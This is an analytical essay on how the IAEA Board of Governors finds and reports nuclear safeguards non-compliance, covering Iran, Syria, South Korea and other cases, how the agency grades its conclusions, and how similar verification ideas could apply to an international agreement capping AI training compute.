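Article 19 of the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) also lets the Board make the same report if it finds, from information the Director General has given it, that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to nuclear explosives. The Board must take into account how much assurance the inspections provided, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

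Neither route requires proof of diversion. If inspectors find the forty-first drum in the shed, the government has broken its duty to declare material, and the Board can find non-compliance under Article XII.C even if the uranium never left the shed. If the government locks inspectors out of the store with the forty declared drums, nobody can tell whether any uranium is missing, and the Board can act under Article 19 for that reason alone. If the Board needed proof, a government could protect itself by locking out the inspectors, the only people who could supply it.

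Neither text defines non-compliance, and the Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* points out that the model agreement does not use the word. The texts also set no standard of proof, no minimum quantity, and no rule on whether a breach has to be deliberate. On a literal reading, a country is in breach if a clerk forgets to report a kilogram of depleted uranium, just as it would be if it built a secret reactor. Hardly anyone would send the clerk's mistake to the Security Council, so somebody has to decide which breaches are serious enough to send.

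The Statute is a little unclear about who determines non-compliance. Article XII.C makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but it requires the Board to act on non-compliance that the Board itself finds. In practice, the Secretariat describes what happened and leaves the Board to decide whether to call it "non-compliance". The Board's rules of procedure also largely leave the Director General to decide whether to report a matter, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

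The Board also has more discretion under Article 19, where it "may" report a state, than under Article XII.C, where it "shall". New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that "shall" is mandatory. But the duty begins only once the Board has found non-compliance, and Article XII.C sets no deadline. The Board can therefore avoid reporting a state by not making the finding, or make the finding and delay the report, and it has done both.

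### Seven determinations, and two cases without one

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. The 2025 finding on Iran makes seven. The table adds South Korea and Egypt, which had also carried out undeclared nuclear work. It lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Case | What came to light | What the Board did | What the Security Council did |
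|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme, uncovered after the Gulf War | Found non-compliance in July and reported it | Condemned Iraq, which was already under sanctions |
| Romania, 1992 | Secret separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the Ceaușescu regime; the new government invited inspectors in | Reported it for information only | Nothing |
| North Korea, 1993 | Signs of more plutonium than it had declared; refusal of access to two sites | Found non-compliance in April (28–2–4) and reported it | Urged North Korea to comply; imposed no sanctions until 2006 |
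| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons programme, which Libya disclosed and gave up | Found non-compliance in March by consensus; reported it for information only | Welcomed Libya's decision |
| Iran, 2005 | Nearly two decades of undeclared enrichment and plutonium work | Found non-compliance in September (22–1–12); reported it in February 2006 (27–3–5) | Made binding demands, then imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
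| Syria, 2011 | A building, destroyed in 2007, that was very likely an undeclared reactor | Found non-compliance in June (17–6–11) and reported it | Nothing |
| Iran, 2025 | Failure to explain undeclared material and activities | Found non-compliance in June (19–3–11); reported it in September 2026 (23–3–8) | Divided over existing sanctions |
| South Korea, 2004 | Laser enrichment of 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%; separation of about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s | Expressed serious concern through its chair; made no finding | Received no report |
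| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium metal and compounds; irradiation experiments over more than a decade | Discussed the matter; made no finding | Received no report |

The Board decides these matters by a majority of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count and no member has a veto, so 17 of the 35 members were enough to find Syria in non-compliance over Russian and Chinese objections. Russia and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, which is probably the main reason the Council did not act on the Syrian report.

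A determination of non-compliance has rarely led to punishment. Only Iran's first case led fairly directly to new sanctions. Iraq's sanctions followed its invasion of Kuwait, and North Korea's came 13 years after the Board's finding, following missile and nuclear tests.

### The charge of inconsistency

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's Department of Safeguards from 1999 to 2005, became the best-known critic of this record. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, he argued that the Security Council should adopt generic resolutions in advance, which would take effect whenever the Board found a state in non-compliance. They could, for example, automatically give inspectors wider powers in that state. States in good standing would have nothing to fear from these resolutions, but they would be fair only if the Board applied the term "non-compliance" consistently. Goldschmidt thought the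 Board had not done so, and he considered it essential to settle what counts as non-compliance.

South Korea and Egypt are the main evidence for the charge. The Board noted that South Korea's quantities of nuclear material were not significant, but South Korea had separated about seven times as much plutonium as Romania, which the Board did report. Cooperation doesn't explain the difference either. South Korea disclosed its experiments and helped inspectors investigate them, but Romania and Libya also cooperated, and the Board reported both for information only, as it could have done with South Korea. The remaining explanation is political. South Korea was a US ally and lobbied hard against a report, whereas the new Romanian government was exposing the misdeeds of the dictatorship it had replaced.

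Goldschmidt also objected to the Board's delay over Iran. The Secretariat described Iran's concealed work in detail in November 2003, but the Board did not call it non-compliance until September 2005.

Defenders of the Board's discretion have a good argument for the delay. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended much of its enrichment work for part of that period, and a report to the Security Council in 2003 might have ended the talks before they achieved anything. But the Board made its finding a month after Iran restarted uranium conversion, and the evidence had been available all along. The timing of the finding followed the state of the negotiations more closely than it followed the evidence.

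They answer that South Korea made its disclosures while preparing declarations under an Additional Protocol (AP) it had just brought into force. If honesty under the AP led straight to the Security Council, other governments might keep quiet about old experiments or refuse the AP altogether. They add that a fixed definition of non-compliance would leave the Board little room to distinguish a few scientists' unauthorised work from a state programme.

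A report does not always bring punishment, which weakens this argument. Romania and Libya suffered nothing from theirs. If the Board had found South Korea non-compliant, praised its openness and reported the case for information only, South Korea would have faced some embarrassment. Making no finding also hurt the Board, since any government accused later could ask why South Korea had been treated differently. Goldschmidt seems to be right about South Korea and Egypt. His case for automatic consequences is weaker, because the Board might well make fewer findings if it knew each one would trigger them.

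### What inspectors found in Syria in 2026

The Board's 2011 finding on Syria relied on the Secretariat's assessment of the building that Israel had bombed at Dair Alzour. Inspectors had visited the site only once, in 2008, after the Syrian government had cleared it. The IAEA (2025) still described the building as "very likely" a reactor.

Syria's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities agreed to let inspectors in. In August 2026 the inspectors visited several places and excavated the reactor site. On 1 September the agency told member states that it was "able to establish" that the former government had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (ABC News, 2026) lists a reactor under construction, a plant that made fuel for it and a storage site. Grossi said the reactor's design was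 "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

Inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so this stock contained roughly 520 kg of it, or about seven significant quantities. Syria would have needed a working reactor and a plutonium separation plant to turn the metal into weapons material. For years the Secretariat had correctly concluded that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful activities. But that conclusion did not cover any of this undeclared material, which was the more important part of Syria's uranium.

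On 9 September 2026 the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Article XII.C has no procedure for clearing a state, so the Board used a resolution. Some questions are still open. The Nordic and Baltic states noted that some sample results were pending (Danish Foreign Ministry, *IAEA Board of Governors*, 2026), and Britain's representative asked for more information on where the uranium came from (Farrey, *Syria*, 2026).

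The Nordic and Baltic states concluded that the new report confirms the earlier findings of the agency and the Board. That is a fair reading, and it supports acting on strong but incomplete evidence. If the Board had insisted on certainty in 2011, it would have had to wait 15 years for an excavation. But one confirmed case does not show how often "very likely" findings turn out to be right, and Syria was unusually well documented.

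It is harder to credit the determination with the result. The same states argued that keeping Syria on the Board's agenda had been "necessary and productive", but the old government did not open its sites in the 13 years it remained in power after the finding. Access came from a change of regime. The unresolved finding may at least have given the new government, which wanted to end Syria's isolation, a reason to settle the matter.

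### Iran, from the 2025 report to the referral

The second Iranian case began in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three places that Iran had never declared. After years of questions, the Board asked the Director General in November 2024 for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared material by spring. The IAEA issued it on 31 May 2025 as document GOV/2025/25.

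Grossi summarised the findings in his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said the three places had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had often failed to give credible answers and had tried to clean up the locations. The agency could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. Grossi also called Iran's refusal to provide early design information on new plants "contrary to its legal obligations", but he did not use the term non-compliance in the statement.

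The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. It based the finding on Iran's poor cooperation since 2019, so its case did not rest only on a programme that had ended two decades earlier.

The Board did not immediately report the finding to the Security Council. Solomon (2025), speaking for the resolution's sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany), said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* that they hoped the eventual report could describe how Iran had "changed its course". Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Board again did not report the finding in September and November 2025 or in March and June 2026.

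In its June 2026 resolution, the Board only "recalls" the 2025 determination of non-compliance, although the Arms Control Association writes that the Board found Iran in non-compliance that month because it had refused access to the bombed facilities. The Board also complained that Iran had withheld information and access for declared material, and IAEA members said they were ready to address the "timing and content" of the overdue report to the Security Council.

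The Board determined that Iran was in non-compliance the day before the first attack, over questions that Iran had been failing to answer since 2019. Iran's argument that the attacks made inspections impossible therefore cannot answer that determination, though it would be relevant to one first made in 2026.

The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, the first such report on Iran in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Some sources give the date as 10 September, probably because the British government published the sponsors' speech that day. China, Russia and Niger voted against the resolution. The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report to the UN in New York (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

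Almost 15 months had passed since the determination, compared with a little over four in 2005–06. The sponsors told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report and had been patient long enough. Their speech, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists each postponement. The postponements weaken their argument, because if the Statute left the Board no choice over timing, the sponsors had helped it neglect its duty for more than a year. More plausibly, the Board must report a finding eventually but has some latitude over when.

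The Security Council was divided within a day. Western governments hold that earlier UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, under a procedure attached to the 2015 nuclear deal, and they wanted to revive the committee that oversees them. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned, and Russia's envoy said Moscow would not allow them to be reimposed "under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The referral also did not reopen the bombed sites to inspectors. When the Board met again on 19 November, the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

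### Did the referral lack a legal basis?

China, Iran and Russia told the Board on the day of the vote that the "referral" lacked a legal basis. Their joint statement, published as Iran's Foreign Ministry's *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), called the 2025 determination "politically motivated and far-fetched" and blamed it for paving the way for the attacks. It does not identify a rule that the Board broke. (A similar phrase earlier in the statement, which news reports have attached to the referral, is about Grossi's reporting on Security Council resolutions that the three governments regard as expired.)

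In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), Iran's ambassador argued that Article XII.C requires "credible and verifiable evidence" of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material in Iran. He also pointed out that in December 2015 the Board had closed its file on Iran's past nuclear work.

Article XII.C does not contain the words about evidence, and failing to declare material is a breach even if no diversion is proven. The Board's 2015 decision to close the file is a better argument against the determination, since the programme described in GOV/2025/25 ended long before then. But inspectors found the particles at the three locations after that decision, and the determination was about Iran's response to questions about them. Article XII.C seems clearly to allow the Board to report the matter, and Article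 19 would have allowed a report even without a finding of non-compliance.

Najafi's demand for some standard of evidence is better founded. A government accused of a breach cannot look up what the Board must show or how sure it must be. The Board decides that case by case, by a vote of governments that may include the accused state's enemies. Iran's government would presumably have rejected the finding under any standard, but a published standard would have helped the eight abstaining members judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

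At the June 2026 meeting, the Russian Federation (2026) had also objected, on behalf of the three governments, that the Director General's report did not recommend any action by the Board. That is how the process is supposed to work. If Grossi had recommended a referral, the same governments could have accused him of exceeding his technical role.

### What the separation protects, and what it costs

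Separating the technical finding from the political decision helps inspectors do their work. They have to return to the same country, ask its officials for records and depend on its government for visas. They can tell officials that an answer is not credible and still return the next month, which would be harder if they also declared the country non-compliant and triggered its referral to the UN Security Council. Inspectors also have no special knowledge of whether a referral would help or wreck a negotiation.

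The arrangement also keeps facts on record that governments would rather not act on. The Secretariat reported South Korea's experiments in detail, although the Board made no finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt could compare that case with Romania's because both were on record. If the Secretariat had also been responsible for the determination, American and South Korean diplomats would have had a reason to press it to describe the experiments more gently.

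The drawbacks mostly affect the determination. Because members vote largely along political lines, even a well-supported finding can look like a move by one bloc against another. In 2011 Syria's supporters could point out that fewer than half of the Board's members had backed the resolution, although the facts turned out to be much as the Secretariat had described them. Because the timing of a finding is also political, an outsider who sees that the Board has made none cannot tell whether there was no serious breach or whether members were waiting for talks to succeed.

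The Secretariat is reluctant to use the word "non-compliance", and most readers other than diplomats in Vienna do not know how to weigh the phrases it uses instead. For example, it called South Korea's failure to report its experiments a matter of "serious concern" and Egypt's failures "a matter of concern".

The separation is less complete than it looks. The Board commissioned GOV/2025/25 and asked specifically about Iran's cooperation and the agency's ability to verify that there had been no diversion, which are the questions it would need answered before making a determination. Governments therefore chose the subject and timing of the technical report on which they then voted, though this does not make the report's answers wrong.

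The Secretariat does make some legal judgements about whether a state has broken a particular rule. It established that Syria had failed to report facilities that its agreement required it to report, and Grossi told the Board that Iran was acting contrary to its obligations on design information.

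## Do the grades state scope or confidence?

An inspector reporting on the forty declared drums can grade a finding by its scope, meaning how much it covers, such as ten of the drums, all forty, or every drum in the country. The inspector can also grade it by confidence, meaning how sure the inspector is that it is true. "The ten drums I opened are full, and I am 99% sure" has narrow scope but high confidence. "There is no other drum in the country, and I am 60% sure" has broad scope but low confidence.

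The IAEA's published conclusions differ in scope. The words "all" and "declared" mark how much material each one covers. No standard conclusion includes a probability or even a word such as "probably". Each reads as a statement of fact, although the agency admits elsewhere that it cannot give absolute assurance.

For any one country and one body of evidence, the broader conclusion can't be more certain than the declared-material conclusion, because it covers everything that conclusion covers and more. If the staff are 99% sure that nobody diverted a country's declared material and, independently, 97% sure that the country has no undeclared material, they can be only about 96% sure that both are true.

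Confidence does help decide which conclusion a state receives. Without an Additional Protocol (AP), the agency cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material, so it leaves that material out of the conclusion. It also left out the uranium in Iran that it could no longer verify. In effect, the Secretariat narrows a conclusion until it is confident enough in what remains. But it has not published how confident it has to be. The minimum may vary, since Ukraine kept its full declared-material conclusion even though inspectors could not reach some of the material.

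### How climate scientists and chemical weapons inspectors word their findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, grades confidence openly, on two scales. The first uses terms for ranges of probability, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. In 2021 the panel judged it very likely that human influence was the main cause of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s. The second scale runs from "very low" to "very high" confidence and rates the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, without a number. Two findings can have the same likelihood but different confidence ratings. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has only glanced at it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first has much better evidence.

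The IAEA used "very likely" in a judgment about the destroyed building at Dair Alzour in Syria, in the background to its 2023 Statement. It gave no probability range, so a reader could not tell whether the staff meant 70% or 99%. The 2026 excavation confirmed the judgment, but it doesn't establish which probability the staff had meant.

Inspectors have a harder task here than climate scientists, because a state may try to hide what they are looking for. The IAEA's glossary defines concealment methods as actions that reduce the probability of detection, such as falsifying records or replacing real fuel with dummy fuel. Any estimate of the chance of detecting a violation therefore depends partly on how well the state has prepared to conceal it.

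The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, also has a team that identifies who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team states its findings to a fixed standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". OPCW (2020) defines this as having reliable evidence that is sufficient for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. The team considers this akin to reasonable suspicion and notes that the International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants on similar grounds. The court requires a much higher standard of proof to convict.

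When the team cannot meet its standard, it narrows the claim, much as the IAEA does. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force aircraft dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It did not have reasonable grounds to identify the specific chain of command behind the orders, so it drew no conclusion about that.

A published standard sets a minimum for the evidence but doesn't show how far the evidence exceeds it. The team had to investigate Ltamenah without entering Syria. For its fifth report, OPCW (2026), on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016, it had full access to the country for the first time and reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It used the same phrase in both cases. Unlike the IAEA, however, the team publishes much of its evidence, including its chemical analyses, so readers can judge how strong each case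 is. Its claims are also easier to support, because a few good pieces of evidence can show that an attack happened, while showing that a country has no secret plant depends on how thorough the search was.

The OPCW's statements about Syria's declared chemical stockpile are closer to the IAEA's work. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, repeats wording that the OPCW has used for years: Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". It also confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. The IAEA's nearest equivalent would be its declared-material conclusion, which covers only declared material and usually leaves completeness open, whereas the OPCW states outright that Syria's declaration falls short.

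This formula is also about scope, and only the details around it convey how much may be missing. Of 26 issues that inspectors had raised since 2014, 19 were still open. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the inspectorate had information pointing to more than 100 others. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) adds that interviews with former Syrian weapons experts further supported the view that the old government had not declared everything.

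A yes-or-no formula like this could stay at "no" indefinitely. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. If he is right, progress will show up in the number of open issues but not in the formula.

### What a clean year is worth

A finding of "no indication" is more reassuring when inspectors were more likely to detect a hidden nuclear programme if one existed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 countries, or 5%, are hiding a programme, and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each one within a year and never raise a false alarm. They will catch 25 of the 50. The other 25 will receive a clean report along with the 950 innocent countries, so a country with a clean report has a 25/975, or about 2.6%, chance of hiding a programme.

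If inspectors detect only one programme in ten, they will catch 5 and miss 45. The chance is then 45/995, or about 4.5%, which is hardly lower than the 5% they started with. In general, where p is the chance of a hidden programme before the inspection and d the chance of detecting one:

chance after a clean year = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The gap widens over several years. If inspectors have an independent chance d each year of detecting a programme that exists throughout, the probability that they miss it falls from (1 − d) after one year to (1 − d)^5 after five.

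| Chance of detection in a year | After one clean year | After five, with independent chances | After five, if inspectors miss the same programmes every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The IAEA's Statement would use the same sentence in every case, even though the risk remaining after five years could be 0.2% or nearly twenty times that. It takes seven clean years of weak inspection to give at least as much reassurance as one clean year of stronger inspection.

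The last column shows what happens when the chances are not independent. Suppose half of all programmes leave dust outdoors, which inspectors always catch, and the other half are in deep tunnels, which inspectors always miss. The first clean year rules out the first type. The next four add nothing, because inspectors would still miss the tunnels. Real inspections probably fall somewhere between the two columns. A government may make a new mistake each year, and the agency acquires new methods, but some blind spots last. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2003, and how much the later years add depends on how often the staff have looked in a new way.

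The 5% starting chance is invented, and it has a large effect on the answer. One clean year with a 50% chance of detection lowers a 20% chance of a hidden programme to about 11%, and a 1% chance to 0.5%. The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. If inspectors saw signs of trouble in one in ten innocent countries and one in ten guilty ones, a clean report would not change the estimated chance of a hidden programme.

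### The case for publishing numbers

The Secretariat could publish the chance that a country has a hidden programme, or only the chance that inspectors would have detected one. Some of the same arguments support both options, but the objections to publishing the chance of a hidden programme are much stronger.

A published detection rate could help readers compare countries. In 2023 Lesotho and Japan both received the broader conclusion, but the Statement doesn't indicate whether inspectors were equally likely to have detected cheating in each country. A detection rate would also show whether coverage of a country was improving from year to year, which readers can't tell from a conclusion whose wording stays the same.

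But a single rate would mix a 90% chance of noticing an empty canister with the chance of finding a secret enrichment plant. These are very different tasks, and the agency plans for them differently. The staff set a performance target for each technical objective in a state. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of "the required detection probability" for the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. For undeclared activity, Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, infers from the agency's presentations that it would set targets as a frequency of office analyses and, where possible, field visits. Arno, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, works out how to choose those frequencies for several fictional states, some with an AP and some without.

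The frequency of reviews measures how much effort the staff put into looking. Reviewing satellite images four times a year may be better than twice, but nobody can convert either figure into a probability of finding a plant under a warehouse roof. Comparable detection rates therefore seem feasible for declared material but mostly infeasible for anything undeclared.

A better argument for publishing numbers is that they would expose weak coverage. The clearest example is states with old small quantities protocols (SQPs), which used to receive a favourable conclusion although inspectors could check nothing there. Staff could still read the press and buy satellite pictures, but their chance of detecting a diversion must often have been close to zero. If that chance is zero, a year without findings leaves a 5% risk of diversion at 5%. If the Secretariat had had to publish a detection rate beside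 each conclusion, it could hardly have kept drawing this one for 18 years after the Board identified the weakness.

The Secretariat eventually addressed the problem without using a number, by drawing no conclusion when coverage was too poor to support one. This remedy doesn't distinguish a country where coverage is just good enough for a conclusion from one where it is excellent.

### The objections, and how far they hold

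Estimating the probability that a country has a secret programme requires a starting figure, and there is no sound way to get one. The Board's seven determinations of non-compliance cover very different breaches and leave out undiscovered ones. Using the same figure for every country would make no sense for a country like Lesotho, while setting separate figures would require the Secretariat to estimate each government's intentions, which its staff deliberately avoid doing.

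This is a strong reason not to publish the chance of a hidden programme, but it doesn't apply to detection rates. A detection rate measures how often inspectors would find a programme if one existed, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely one is. Readers can supply that estimate themselves, and governments with intelligence services already have views about their neighbours. For secret plants, however, the detection rate is also hard to estimate, because the agency can count the undeclared activities it has found but not the ones it has missed.

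Publishing rates could also help a government that wants to cheat. If it learned that inspectors covered one storage site at 90% and another at 20%, it would know to divert material from the second. A low figure might also embolden a government that had assumed inspectors were better than they are, weakening deterrence, which is one purpose of safeguards. For these reasons the agency keeps its approach to each state and its yearly plan of activities internal.

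For declared material, keeping detection rates secret protects less than it appears to, because the inspected government sees the inspectors arrive and can count the canisters they measure. The IAEA also consults the state when it develops the approach, particularly about field measures. The government best placed to cheat can therefore already estimate much of its own detection rate, while other governments, which rely on the conclusion, mostly cannot. The Secretariat could limit the remaining risk by publishing averages for groups of similar facilities after the year ends. The objection to publishing is much stronger for undeclared activity, because a government usually doesn't know which images IAEA staff bought or which of its suppliers talked to them.

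Diplomats would have numbers to bargain over as well as words. A government that received 35% when its neighbour received 60% would demand an explanation, and probably a better figure. But governments already argue over words, as the long dispute over the State-level concept showed, and a rate calculated from the number of canisters and the size of the sample leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "serious concern". A rate based on analysts' judgement would still leave plenty, and the Secretariat would find it hard to show that it had not given in to pressure.

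The last objection is false precision. A figure of 2.6% looks like a measurement even when every input was a guess. The IPCC uses ranges, and switches to its verbal scale when the evidence doesn't support a probability. The IAEA could do the same. It already sorts its sampling of declared material into high, medium and low levels, and it could publish how much of the material in a group of states it had checked at each level. For large reprocessing plants, it would have to include a warning about measurement error.

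For undeclared activity, the IAEA could publish what its staff did without estimating what they would have caught. Much of this information is already in the restricted part of its yearly report. The IAEA could release the tables of inspection activity from that part a year or two late without making any new judgement about any government. Outsiders could then see that one country's clean report followed dozens of visits and another's followed none.

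## What the same grades would say about an AI agreement

Governments that wanted to limit the power of new AI models would need something inspectors could count. Developers train a large model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, usually for months. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. An agreement could cap the number of calculations, or operations, in one training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10^26 operations as having emerged as a standard threshold for closer scrutiny. This section uses that figure as an example cap.

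The cap on training compute would replace the significant quantity, but there is far less agreement on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds caps in four, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, whereas critics of the IAEA's significant quantities want them cut by a factor of about eight. The physics of a bomb also puts some limit on how much people can disagree about those quantities. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model,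 and the number falls as training methods improve.

### Translating the nuclear terms

| Nuclear safeguards | AI agreement | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material | Chips on a state's register | A chip can break the rules without leaving its rack |
| Declared facility | Registered data centre | Several distant sites can work on one training run |
| Undeclared material | Unregistered chips and hidden data centres | A chip that is switched off leaves no dust for inspectors to sample |
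| Diversion | Removing registered chips, or using them for an unreported run above the cap | The second kind of violation moves nothing |
| Significant quantity | The cap on operations | The cap depends on time as well as on the number of chips |
| Conversion time | The time the chips need to reach the cap | It shrinks as the number of chips grows |
| Continuity of knowledge | An unbroken record of chips, their use and the model's weights | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |

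Inspectors of an AI agreement would have an easier job than the IAEA in one respect, because AI chips depend on fewer manufacturers. Belfield notes that many steps in making the chips have one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment on the main international list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59. Hardly any state could make its own advanced chips, though a state can mine its own uranium.

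The poorest match is diversion. A government that wants a bomb has to take uranium out of peaceful use, and that leaves a shortfall somewhere. A government that wants an oversized model can leave every chip where inspectors counted it and run a different program. Inspectors would therefore have to account for what the chips did, using a balance much like the one for plutonium:

unexplained operations = operations the chips could have done − operations that verified records explain

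The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do up to 989 trillion operations per second. Chips rarely run at their peak, so this estimate assumes about half that, or 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A site with 100,000 such chips could do about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors could account for that total only to within 6.3%, the unexplained part could hide a run of 10^26 operations. At a site with a million chips, an error of 0.63% would be enough. Large data centres would therefore have the same problem as large reprocessing plants.

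*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the nuclear comparison as useful but significantly limited. It also reports the view that the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of precursors is a strong analogy. The chemical analogy seems right for the chips themselves. Like many industrial chemicals, they are harmless until someone uses them for a forbidden purpose, and they have many more lawful uses than forbidden ones.

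### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the IAEA uses and keeps its test of whether declarations are correct and complete. This working paper from the American research organisation RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

Inspectors would have to verify four claims. For a declaration to be correct, the operator must have done the work it reported, and that work must have complied with the rules. For it to be complete, the declared data centres must have done no other large-scale work, and the state must have no hidden data centres. The IAEA makes a similar distinction when it looks separately for undeclared processing at declared sites and for undeclared material elsewhere.

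Baker and colleagues then propose six layers of verification, each a set of methods that could check all four claims if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they do; some could refuse work that breaks the rules | Early versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices read samples of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
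| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors rerun samples of declared work on trusted computers | Several technical problems are unsolved, and a margin of error would remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps rewards | Could start with little preparation; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
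| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation; results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies, intercepts and cyber operations | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the results |

The first three layers could give the most detailed evidence, but they are the furthest from use. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security section of the kind experts recommend. Owners might have to replace the chips already in use if they proved too insecure. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

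A cheating government would fake whichever of the four claims was easiest, so a layer is only about as strong as its weakest check. This is why Baker and colleagues want several layers. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance.

The six layers are described as "largely independent", which seems generous for the last three. Apart from messages that intelligence agencies intercept, all three depend on somebody talking or making a mistake, so a government could weaken them all at once by confining the secret to a small, loyal team. That would be difficult while projects are large. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. Keeping the team small would become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

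Newer work has made the network approach more concrete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which inspectors record a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. They can later require the operator to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This would help inspectors detect undeclared work at a known site, but the paper doesn't cover the search for hidden chips.

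Inspectors could also make up for missing technology with more access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately, although most of the methods they review need years of research. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions with an existing model, but they could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. This resembles the IAEA's use of containment, since inspectors would verify a physical restriction instead of measuring everything the chips do.

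### Chips that nobody declared

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, examined how this heat becomes harder to detect as a site gets smaller.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
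| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that inspectors could usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s if nobody was hiding it. If a government was hiding it, inspectors could not rule out sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

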